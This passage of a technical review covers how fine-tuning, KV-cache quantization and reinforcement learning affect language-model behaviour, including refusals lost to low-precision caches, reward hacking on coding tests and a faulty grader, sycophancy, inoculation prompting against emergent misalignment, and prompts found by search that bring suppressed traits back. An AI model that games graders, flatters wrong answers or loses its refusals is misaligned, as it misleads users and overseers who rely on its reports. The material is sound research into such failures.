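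### Adapters that leave the prompt unchanged

Patching shows where ordinary training happens to put a behaviour. Training an adapter that cannot alter the prompt shows whether the behaviour needs any change there. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, use the original weights up to a chosen position and the adapted weights afterwards:

before the switch: k_i = W_K x_i, v_i = W_V x_i

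from the switch on: k_i = (W_K + Δ_K) x_i, v_i = (W_V + Δ_V) x_i

They adapt the queries in the same way. Every internal state before the switch is identical to the starting model's, so the adapter can use that model's cache without mismatch. In their benchmark tests, the switch came at the template tokens that open the reply, which corresponds to position 24 in the conversation about locks.

Across seven tasks and four models, the median difference in accuracy between activated and ordinary LoRA was zero, and ordinary LoRA was 0.6 points more accurate on average. Individual results ranged from 35% for activated LoRA and 86% for ordinary LoRA on one Hindi task with Llama 3.1 8B, to 79% for activated and 61% for ordinary on a reasoning task with Mistral 7B. An activated adapter for detecting jailbreaks reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary one.

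Greenewald and colleagues observe that activated adapters sometimes need a higher rank, meaning more trainable parameters in the correction to each weight matrix. They suggest that ordinary LoRA can compress information into the prompt's keys and values, where the adapted queries can easily pick it up. An activated adapter leaves those keys and values unchanged, so it has to do more of the processing on the tokens that follow.

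Woo, Kim and colleagues restrict the change even further in *ICaRus*. They divide the model into a part that writes the cache and a part that predicts tokens from it, and train only the second. They report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary task-specific fine-tuning.

These results agree with the patching experiments on capabilities, since a model can learn many tasks without changing how it processes the prompt. They are also consistent with the results for conventions, because a fine-tune may put a habit in the prompt's keys and values when training can change them, yet still be able to learn it elsewhere if they are fixed. The published tests of activated LoRA cover classification, question answering and rewriting, but not personas or a model's own refusals.

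### Fine-tuned weights at chosen positions

Nief and colleagues built hybrid models to study invented film credits. In these hybrids, later positions attend to the keys and values that the fine-tuned weights produce at the chosen positions. Swapping weights instead of cached states avoids a problem with ordinary activation patching, where replacing an activation late in the network also overwrites everything earlier layers had added at that position. This makes it hard to tell whether a layer retrieved the information or only passed it on.

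The two positions that mattered were the actor's name and the last token before the answer, and the model could get the fact at either one. It could add the fact to its representation of the name while processing the name, and later tokens would then get the fact through the cache. Or it could retrieve the fact at the last token. In some models and sentences, one of these routes was enough.

In Gemma and Llama, retrieval at the last token depended mainly on the feedforward layers, which process each position separately, and on the matrices that write attention's output into the residual stream. It also needed attention trained on the form of the task, but this could come from a model trained on similar sentences without the particular fact. Learning to attend to the right name was therefore partly separate from learning which name to produce.

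In Nief and colleagues' work, the important prompt position was a name, whereas Loos and Eberle found the largest effects at template and system-prompt tokens. Training may put each behaviour at whichever tokens reliably signal that it's needed. A fact about one actor is needed only when that actor comes up, while a habit of writing in German applies to every conversation. This comparison is tentative because Nief and colleagues used pretrained models and plain sentences without a chat template.

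### Refusals when the cache is stored at low precision

A cache computed with the model's own weights can also lose information, because serving systems often quantize it, which means rounding its keys and values to save memory. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took the requests that each model refused at full precision and counted how many it answered after they rounded its cache, leaving its weights unchanged.

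With its cache stored at 4 bits per number, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 3%. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% at the same precision. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits, and Llama 3.1 also had no large loss until 2 bits. In real serving software, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with a common 8-bit cache format and 7.1% with a more precise 8-bit format.

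Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to refusal depending on only a few directions. Four bits allow 16 levels, with 15 steps between them. If all coordinates of a key share one scale and the largest ranges over 30 units, each step is 2 units wide, and a coordinate that varies by only 1 unit rounds to almost the same value every time. This rounding erases any safety information in that coordinate, even though the average error is small. Giving small groups of coordinates their own scales, or keeping the most sensitive layers at full precision, recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals.

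This shows that refusals in broadly aligned models depend on details of the cache, but it is weak evidence about where training put them, because the rounding affects the reply's keys and values as well as the prompt's, and the models weren't compared with their versions from before safety training. In Qwen2.5, rounding the first layer alone to 3 bits removed 68.8% of refusals. That layer's keys and values are computed from each token separately, before attention combines any of them, so they can't contain a judgement about the whole request. Rounding them presumably corrupts information that later layers need to make that judgement.

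Some of the models that lost refusals also got worse in other ways. Qwen's perplexity rose more than a thousandfold at 6 bits. At 2 bits, Yi-9B complied with many unsafe requests but also refused 85.2% of safe ones, up from 2.0%. Mistral-7B at 4 bits is the clearest evidence that refusals can fail while the model otherwise predicts text almost as well as before.

Other compression methods discard cache entries instead of rounding them. *AnchorKV* (2026) modifies such a method by using a harm-related direction in the keys to help decide which tokens to keep. This reduced the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 68% to 13% and lowered the score on a long-document benchmark by about one point. The keys, like the residual stream, therefore carry a usable safety signal.

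## Training under a fixed system prompt

Loos and Eberle patched cached prompts token by token and found that the habits and misaligned tendencies their fine-tuned models had learned depended most on tokens that stayed the same across training examples. A system prompt that appears in every example is a long run of such tokens. The model might learn to behave a certain way only under that prompt, or it might learn to behave that way everywhere. Developers can want either outcome. A playful persona should stay with the prompt that asks for it, but honesty shouldn't depend on the wording of a system prompt.

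OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a behaviour that was rewarded under one system prompt but also increased without it. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which a system prompt switched on. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI applied a reward for this style only under the Nerdy prompt, and the reward tended to favour replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the habit stayed strongest where OpenAI had rewarded it. But as mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. GPT-5.5 later showed the same habit, although it never had a Nerdy setting. It could also have learned the habit from its supervised fine-tuning data, in which many example replies mentioned the creatures.

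### Measuring how far a behaviour spreads

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to explain why some behaviours spread like this while others stay with their prompt. They measure the difference with a score called narrowness. Let B(s; t) be the average rate of a behaviour under system prompt s, in a model trained under system prompt t. Then

narrowness(t) = B(t; t) − (1/n) Σ B(s; t)

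where the sum runs over the n other test prompts, leaving out any that explicitly ask for the behaviour.

For example, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The model mentioned them in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts, a narrowness of 16.6 points. When they trained it under the same prompt to exploit coding tests, the rates were 69.0% and 69.5%. Narrowness was −0.5 points, so the behaviour had spread completely to the other prompts. A model that had learned nothing would also score about zero, so the score is hard to interpret without the two rates.

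### A default persona beneath the others

In the Persona Hierarchy Model, a chat model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays unless a system prompt sets up a different one. Particular prompts set up local personas, such as a pirate or a tutor. The central hypothesis is that the default persona also influences behaviour under the local ones. Trained behaviour should therefore spread more widely to other prompts when the training prompt brings out the default persona than when it brings out a very different one.

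Zhao and colleagues motivate this with a test of how far a system prompt can override a trained default. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. Then they added either a safety prompt, which told the model to refuse such requests, or a malicious prompt, which told it to accept everything:

| System prompt | Harmful requests accepted, starting model | Harmful requests accepted, trained model |
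|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| safety | 0.0% | 26.2% |
| malicious | 76.1% | 100.0% |

The safety prompt undid about three quarters of the new behaviour, and the malicious prompt overrode the starting model's refusals about as often. System prompts therefore have a strong effect here, but they don't fully override training. Both prompts told the model to answer only "ACCEPT" or "REFUSE", so the test measures the model's verdict and not whether it would go on to write anything harmful. The remaining 26.2% is also weak evidence for a persona in particular. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses under every prompt, so some of the new behaviour would be likely to carry over under almost any explanation.

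### Distance from the default persona

A better test is whether the model's internal states before training predict how far a behaviour will spread. Zhao and colleagues ran each starting model on N = 10,000 web texts under each system prompt s, and averaged the residual stream h at the final input token, from which the model predicts the start of its reply:

μ(s) = (1/N) Σ h(s, xᵢ)

They call this average the prompt's persona vector. A prompt's distance from the default persona is then

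d(s) = 1 − cos(μ(s), μ(default))

averaged over layers 11 to 19 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, and 6 to 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "Default" here means the chat template with no system message added.

The researchers fine-tuned both models on four behaviours, using 15 system prompts for each, which gave 120 trained models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, and reward hacking. Reward hacking here meant writing code that recognises the visible test cases without solving the problem. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant.", a string of random tokens, and prompts that cast the model as a secretary, an amnesiac or an alchemist's homunculus.

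Prompts farther from the default persona produced narrower behaviours. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few extreme prompts may account for part of the fit. Zhao and colleagues use distance to predict which of two prompts will keep a behaviour narrower, not to estimate how far it will spread.

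Another difficulty is that some of the prompts, such as "Keep your reasoning short and concise," ask for one of the trained behaviours. A model that already follows this instruction has less to learn from examples of short reasoning, so the behaviour might stay narrow regardless of the distance.

### Patching the system prompt and the assistant header

To find which parts of the prompt narrow and broad behaviours depend on, Zhao and colleagues patched Qwen3-4B models trained to mention goblins or to reward hack. As a trained model processed a request under its training prompt, they replaced its residual stream at one layer with the starting model's. They did this either at every position before the user's words (1 to 14 in the conversation about locks) or at the assistant header (24 to 26 in the same conversation).

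In the reward-hacking models, patching the middle layers (roughly 11 to 19) reduced reward hacking, while patching layers 0 to 8 or 20 to 35 did not. For the model trained under "You are a helpful assistant.", patching the assistant header at layer 16 lowered reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

In the models whose goblin habit stayed narrow, patching the system prompt and user header removed much of the habit, while patching the assistant header removed little. The helpful-assistant model, whose habit had spread, showed the reverse. With reward hacking, the assistant header mattered more in most models, but the earlier positions gained influence as the behaviour became narrower.

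Zhao and colleagues suggest that the assistant header carries the influence of the default persona, while the positions before the user's message carry local personas. A simpler reading is that every conversation contains the assistant header, so a behaviour that depends on it can appear under any system prompt, while a behaviour that depends on the states over one particular prompt disappears along with that prompt. This would be true even if those states had nothing to do with personas. Persona distance could still help explain why training under one prompt changes the states over the header more, while training under another changes the states over the prompt more.

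Patching a single layer also leaves much of the trained computation in place. By the middle layers, the assistant header has already taken in information from earlier positions, as in the hybrid of pretrained and chat Gemma, so a patch to the header may remove some information that came from the system prompt. Later layers still use the trained weights and may restore some of the behaviour. The drop from 72% to 46% therefore probably underestimates how much the behaviour depends on the prompt as a whole, and the split between the two regions is only approximate. Loos and Eberle avoided this problem by swapping the cache in every layer at once, but they didn't compare narrow and broad behaviours.

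### Moving a prompt towards the default

If a system prompt's distance from the default persona matters, reducing that distance before training should make the trained behaviour spread further. Zhao and colleagues first reduced it indirectly, by training a model on one behaviour with no system prompt and then on a second behaviour under a system prompt. When the first behaviour was the goblin one, the narrowness of sycophancy trained second fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. The first stage had also moved the persona vectors of the prompts used in the second stage closer to the default.

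The reductions were larger when both stages taught the same behaviour. For goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8. Much of this drop is unsurprising, since the first stage had already spread goblins to 46.4% of replies under other prompts. But the second stage raised this to 68.0%, so it also had an effect beyond its own prompt.

They also reduced the distance directly. Under the prompt for a nerdy, playful mentor, they trained the model to reproduce what it would write with no system prompt, using 8,000 web texts. Then they taught it each behaviour under the mentor prompt. For comparison, they trained other models to imitate a different persona first:

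| Earlier training | Distance of the mentor prompt from the default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, sycophancy | Narrowness, reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| mentor imitates the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| mentor imitates a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| echo imitates an amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Imitating the default persona reduced narrowness for all three behaviours, as the hypothesis predicts. The goblin result is harder to explain, because the habit stayed almost as tied to its prompt as before even though the distance fell by 94%. Something besides distance must have kept it there, perhaps that goblins suit a playful mentor better than a plain assistant. Sycophancy also became less narrow in the control (last row), which had little to do with the mentor prompt, so some of that change probably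 came from the extra training itself.

### Preserving the default persona during training

Developers can also try to stop the spread by holding the model's default behaviour in place. Zhao and colleagues call this persona-preserving regularization. Let f₀ be the starting model and f the model in training. While the model learns a behaviour under one system prompt, the loss also penalizes changes to its responses under the default prompt:

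loss = task loss + average of D(f₀ ‖ f) under the default prompt

The penalty reduced the goblin habit that Qwen3-4B learned under "You are a helpful assistant." from 39.4% to 4.5% of replies under other prompts, while the habit became slightly more common under the training prompt. Reward hacking under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 10.7%. The penalty applied to changes under only one prompt, but the behaviour also became less common under prompts it didn't cover, which supports the idea of a shared component.

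They then tried a version of the penalty in reinforcement learning, where Qwen3-4B solved programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader gave full marks if the model's answer defined its own test function and that function ran without an error. The model trained under a system prompt for an expert programmer, and the researchers tested it under that prompt, with no system prompt, as a helpful assistant, and under a prompt that forbade reward hacking. The table gives the range over the four:

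| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 37.3–43.3% | 0.0% |
| reinforcement learning, no penalty | 43.3–45.4% | 41.8–54.7% |
| ordinary KL penalty | 38.9–42.0% | 0.0% |
| persona-preserving penalty | 42.7–45.1% | 0.0–0.2% |

Without a penalty, reward hacking reached 53.6% even under the prompt that forbade it. The ordinary KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point under the training prompt, also eliminated the hacking but lost most of the accuracy gain. The persona-preserving penalty kept more of that gain, though the difference was only a few points and varied between runs.

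This result differs from confinement, because hacking almost vanished under the training prompt too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to stumble on the exploit, so reinforcement learning had fewer chances to reward it. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples teach the behaviour directly, so the model learns it despite the penalty, which affects only where the behaviour appears.

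### Persona or wording?

Prompts that set up similar personas often use similar words, so a correlation with persona distance could partly reflect wording. The clearest evidence about wording comes from inoculation prompting, a method that tries to tie an unwanted trait to a prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on data with an unwanted trait, using a system prompt that asked for the trait, and removed the prompt after training. One model was trained on Spanish replies written in capitals, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without the prompt, it answered in English but often still used capitals. Tan and colleagues argue that the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it responds in general.

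The trait can return when a new prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included answers in the persona of Hitler, marked by an unusual format. During training they used an inoculation prompt, the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When later asked for that format without a system prompt, these models almost never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without the inoculation prompt did so 31% of the time. When the test included the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", and ranged from 0% to 90% between training runs under "When roleplaying, be funny!"

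*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness with a special quarantine token. Negating the prompt often still brought the misbehaviour back. One remedy, used in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), is to include good examples under neutral, unrelated and negated prompts so that the model learns which prompts should not trigger the trait.

Shared wording doesn't explain every case. Dubiński and colleagues also inoculated GPT-4.1 against the effects of insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" later made it misaligned, though the two prompts share only a few ordinary words. Distinctive wording also doesn't always confine a behaviour to the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice under the prompt "The session number is 849172." It gave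 misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time under that prompt and 48.8% under others. When the training prompt instead made it a homunculus, the rates were 67.0% and 27.7%. The unusual persona confined the behaviour better than the unusual number did, as the persona account predicts.

The meaning of the training prompt also matters. In Tan's insecure-code experiments, prompts that described the unwanted behaviour reduced misalignment, but a meaningless trigger and a similarly worded prompt without the description did not. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* likewise found that prompts asking for the trait worked better than placebos. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, whereas a prompt that acted only as a switch would have fully restored the trait.

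Training can also tie a behaviour to context other than a system prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful replies. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked it to format those answers as Python strings, 25.0% were misaligned. The model had linked the misaligned behaviour to the look of a coding task, which the experiments with fixed system prompts don't cover.

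### A trained token as the whole system prompt

Any user can bring the trait back by typing an English inoculation prompt. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) therefore replaced the prompt with a new token that ordinary typing can't produce. They kept the model frozen and trained only the vectors that represent the token at the model's input and output, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. They then fine-tuned the model with this token as the entire system prompt for every harmful example, mixed in clean examples under other prompts, and removed the token before the model was used.

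Africa and Holmes tested this on three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. After training on reckless advice about extreme sports, Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers 32.1% of the time when a user typed the English inoculation prompt it was trained with. The version trained with the new token did so 0.1% of the time under the same typed prompt. The trait returned when they put the token back, so it was still in the weights.

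In OLMo-3.1-32B, the new token's trained embedding stayed close to that of "thing", its starting point, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. Typing "thing" still didn't bring the reckless advice back, so at least in this model, distance between the new token's embedding and those of ordinary words doesn't explain the failure.

The separation appeared in the activations instead. Africa and Holmes recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt, in the middle third of the layers, under the token and under about 1,040 typed system prompts. They divided the distance from the token's state to the nearest typed prompt's state by the typical gap between neighbouring typed prompts:

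| Model | Before fine-tuning under the token | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Gemma | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| OLMo | 1.3 | 22.4 |

After fine-tuning, 95% of typed prompts scored below about 2 on the same measure. So in Gemma and OLMo, the token's state moved away from ordinary prompts only during the fine-tuning that taught the harmful behaviour. Training the token first still helped. When the researchers skipped that step and gave the token a fixed copy of the embedding of "thing", typing "thing" brought the trait back in Qwen and Gemma almost as strongly as the token did.

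These measurements fit the view that a behaviour is tied more to the internal state a prompt produces than to the prompt's words. But they are only distances, and Africa and Holmes didn't patch the states to test whether they cause the protection. An automated search using the models' gradients also found typed prompts that got past the protection, bringing back much of the reckless advice in Gemma and some of it in OLMo. These prompts mixed explicit requests for bad advice with strings of nonsense, and they didn't bring the model's internal state close to the one the token produces.

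The method failed on harassment and on sycophancy about arithmetic. In the sycophancy test, the token's state was well separated from those of typed prompts. Yet Qwen still agreed with an average of 27.4% of wrong answers across tests with no system prompt and with several kinds of prompt that didn't ask for sycophancy. The average was 17.7% after training with an English inoculation prompt and clean examples. Much of the sycophancy had never become tied to the token, so it remained when the token was removed.

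## Which response tokens change when models are trained to reason

Training under a fixed system prompt can tie a habit to the model's internal states over that prompt, but reasoning training mostly concerns the text the model writes itself. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes a small share of the model's token predictions a lot and leaves most of them almost unchanged, even though all the tokens in a solution, which may run to thousands, share one score for the final answer.

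### Measuring divergence along a solution

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B, a purely pretrained model, with two versions of it trained with RLVR. One was trained with DAPO, which lets the model move fairly freely away from its starting point, and the other with SimpleRL, which is more restrictive. Each trained model wrote 32 solutions to every problem in AIME 2024, a difficult US school mathematics competition. The researchers then used teacher forcing to compare each trained model with the base model on these solutions, so the results describe the trained model's ordinary output.

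They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's probabilities, p and q, with their average M = ½(p + q):

JS = ½ D(p‖M) + ½ D(q‖M)

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever model comes first, unlike KL divergence, and it can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69). Suppose the starting model would continue a solution with "So" 75% of the time and "Wait" 25%, while the trained model would use "So" 20% of the time and "Wait" 80%. The divergence is then 0.16. Meng and colleagues call anything above 0.1 high.

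The main results cover only the most likely tokens, those that together make up 70% of each model's probability, because the models sampled from this restricted set. This hides small changes. If training raised "So" from 75% to 99%, the restricted set would contain only "So" in both models, and the divergence would be zero. However, repeating the measurement with estimates of the full probabilities gave much the same pattern.

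Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Most positions were also unchanged in Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and on a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Where the changed positions lie

Average divergence was highest near the start of a solution, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. Meng and colleagues link the early peak to choosing an approach, and the late rise to formatting the answer and deciding when to stop. Individual solutions varied widely, with isolated spikes throughout.

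The changed positions also tended to be ones where the starting model was uncertain. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is 0.56 for a 75–25 split between two tokens and 0.06 for a 99–1 split. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, on mathematics text, a token's entropy had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the size of the change in its log-probability. The 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70.3% of the total change.

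High entropy doesn't explain every change. SimpleRL mostly changed uncertain predictions, but DAPO also changed some confident ones. A comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B suggests that much of this difference comes from DAPO's limit on how much a single update can raise a token's probability. Loosening that limit from 0.2 to 0.28 spread the changes over more positions, including more where the starting model had been confident.

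Tokens at high-divergence positions included common function words, terms used in reasoning and fragments of equations. Numerals, operators and the fixed parts of mathematical expressions mostly stayed the same. A token's identity alone is a poor predictor of divergence, since "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions even though most of its occurrences showed almost no change.

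Not all fine-tuning produces such sparse changes. When Meng and colleagues trained the same starting model to imitate 42,000 worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model, far more positions changed, and the divergence stayed elevated throughout the response.

### Swapping token choices between the models

To test whether the few large changes account for the gain in accuracy, Meng and colleagues had one model write a solution and let the other choose the next token wherever the divergence passed a threshold. They did this in both directions:

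| Model writing the solution | Model choosing the swapped tokens | Benchmark | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | SimpleRL | AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Starting model | AIME 2024 | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Starting model | DAPO | AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Starting model | AIME 2024 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
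| Starting model | SimpleRL | AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| SimpleRL | Starting model | AIME 2025 | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| Starting model | DAPO | AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0% | over 33% |
| DAPO | Starting model | AIME 2025 | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

The counts exclude cases where both models picked the same token. Most of the starting model's substitutes looked reasonable in context but still made the trained model's solutions go wrong.

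The final accuracies are not very surprising. If one model supplies the token wherever the two disagree substantially, the mixture behaves much like that model, because the two make nearly the same predictions everywhere else. The experiment also shows how few tokens that model needs to supply.

The results with a limited number of swaps are more informative, because the original model must finish the solution alone. Its accuracy rose steadily as it received more of the trained model's token choices, and even the first few helped. The trained model's accuracy fell just as steadily as it received more of the original model's choices. Accuracy improved much more slowly when DAPO's tokens were inserted at random positions.

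### The direction of the change

Divergence and entropy describe all the options at a position, but not whether training favoured the token that the model actually picked. In a companion paper, Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, used the signed log-probability difference:

Δ(y) = ln p_trained(y) − ln p_start(y)

In the example above, Δ is ln(0.80/0.25) = 1.16 for "Wait" and ln(0.20/0.75) = −1.32 for "So". The starting model picked each token, and the token was replaced only if Δ fell below a negative threshold. This rule would replace "So" but keep "Wait", which training had made more likely. A rule based on divergence or entropy would trigger a replacement whichever word the starting model picked.

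They tested this on AIME 2024 with three trained models:

| Trained model | Tokens replaced | Starting model's accuracy with replacements | Trained model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 32B | 8.8% | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B | 10.8% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| UniReason, 14B | 5.4% | 53.7% | 54.6% |

Selecting tokens by divergence took more replacements to reach the same accuracy, and selecting by entropy took even more. Part of the difference probably comes from replacements that leave the token unchanged. In Meng's DAPO experiment on AIME 2024, the divergence rule selected 11.9% of positions for replacement, but the token changed at only 7.8%.

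Huang and colleagues also point out that Δ has a long positive tail on text from the trained model and a long negative tail on text from the starting model, while entropy and divergence look nearly the same on both. This contrast follows partly from how Δ is defined, since its mean on the trained model's text is the KL divergence between the two models and so must be positive. The replacement experiment is better evidence that the sign of Δ is useful.

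On some problems, accuracy dropped after the first few replacements and recovered only with more. Huang and colleagues suggest that the early replacements left the starting model with unfamiliar text that it couldn't continue coherently.

### Why updates concentrate on unlikely tokens

Huang and colleagues explain the sparsity by the size of the gradient. Let z_j be the model's raw score for token j, and y the token it sampled. The derivative of ln p(y) with respect to z_j is 1 − p(y) when j is y, and −p(j) for every other token. Adding up the absolute values gives

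total gradient = 2|w| (1 − p(y))

where w mainly reflects whether the solution scored above or below the average for its problem. With w = 1, a token that had a probability of 0.99 gets a gradient of 0.02, and one that had a probability of 0.10 gets 1.8. This resembles the argument that safety training teaches a model little about words it already expects, but here it applies to solutions the model samples itself.

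Models rarely sample unlikely tokens, so the average update size over possible choices also matters. This average is 2|w|(1 − Σp²), or 0.75|w| for a 75–25 split between two tokens and about 0.04|w| for a 99–1 split. Uncertain positions therefore receive much larger updates on average, which helps explain the link with entropy.

However, a large gradient doesn't guarantee a lasting change. If two words are equally likely and lead to correct answers equally often, their updates should mostly cancel out over many solutions. Selecting positions by entropy would still include that one, which may be why this method makes so many unnecessary replacements.

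Huang and colleagues tested the role of unlikely tokens by preventing Qwen2.5-Math-7B from sampling them during DAPO training. Excluding even the least likely 5% of the probability mass at each step substantially reduced final accuracy. This shows that the model needs those tokens to learn, but the restriction also limited the solutions it could generate, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of gradient size. Giving unlikely tokens more weight in training raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 42.1% to 43.8%.

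### Promoting tokens the starting model already considered

RLVR mostly promotes tokens that the starting model already ranked highly. At the high-divergence positions Meng identified, the trained model's most likely token was among the starting model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Only about 5% of the DAPO model's most likely tokens had a probability below 0.01 in the starting model.

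In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) found similar numbers in four pairs of Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Training changed the most likely token at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the new one had ranked second or third on average before training. Replacing the starting model's token with the trained model's wherever the two differed reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. It necessarily did, because both models always output their most likely token and the replacements therefore recreated the trained model's text.

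Akgül and colleagues ran a better test by training a small adapter on 50 problems. They rewarded and penalized tokens only where the starting model's entropy was high, and held its other predictions in place. Across six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 35.1% to 47.2%, compared with 41.0% for SimpleRL and 48.5% for Open-Reasoner-Zero. Changing the model's choices at uncertain positions can therefore produce most of the gain, although the adapter's weights still affect every position.

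Training methods differ in how far they move a model from the tokens it was already likely to choose. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a modified form of RLVR. With this method, tokens that started with a probability below 0.001 became the most likely token more than ten times as often as with the other methods in the paper's comparison.

### Learning when to reason

A model may already have the words for checking a step or trying another approach but seldom use them at the right moment. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR mainly corrects this.

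The researchers first used a trained model's internal states to sort the sentences in its reasoning into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, they trained a vector that, when added to the starting model's residual stream, made that model more likely to produce the trained model's next token. Then the starting model wrote solutions while the trained model ran alongside it. Where the two disagreed about the next token, the researchers used the trained model's internal state to choose which vector to add.

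For four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, this closed an average of 76% of the accuracy gap while steering about 5% to 12% of tokens. For five models whose training included imitating worked solutions, it closed about 11%. Three of the models started from Qwen2.5-32B, so their results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, are easy to compare:

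| Trained model | Starting model | Starting model with steering | Trained model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (reinforcement learning) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill (imitation) | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ (imitation, then reinforcement learning) | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Both the choice of steering vector and the timing mattered. In tests on the 1.5B and 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero models, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing a category at random closed 20% to 28%, and using random vectors made accuracy worse than not steering at all. Steering at random positions closed 28% of the gap for the 32B model and lowered accuracy for the 1.5B model.

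These results support the idea that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use its reasoning skills, but they don't fully separate this from learning how to reason. The researchers fitted the vectors to the trained model's token choices, so the vectors may contain some of what that model learned. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for imitation could also mean that a handful of vectors can't express those changes, rather than that the starting model lacks the skills. The 76% average also includes weaker results on harder problems, where the method closed only about half to three fifths of the gap for the 7B and 32B models.

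*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction in a base model's activations that made the reasoning model backtrack, meaning that it abandoned one line of work and tried another. The same direction didn't make the base model backtrack. The representation existed before training, but training seems to have changed how the model uses it.

### Why the changes are more spread out than in refusals

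Shallow alignment also changes few tokens, but they are mostly the first few of a refusal. Reasoning training also changes tokens somewhat more often at the start, but accuracy kept rising as Meng and colleagues inserted more of the trained model's tokens along the solution, so a good opening alone didn't recover the whole gain.

The difference probably comes from when the outcome is settled, as Young's analysis of shallow alignment would predict. A solution can still go wrong at the tenth step, so later choices still affect the reward and training still changes them. The experiments cover mathematics and some science, so they don't show where in the response a reasoning model's refusal is determined.

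### Broad internal changes behind sparse outputs

As with harmful answers, similar predictions can come from different internal states. For example, in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used RLVR to train a single vector, which they added to the last layer's output at every position. This closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the starting model and the fully trained one.

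The vector was the same everywhere, but it mainly affected the first token of the reply, where it made "To" more likely. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, gave about three quarters of the vector's gain. So for this model, a considerable part of what training adds can come from the first word of the reply.

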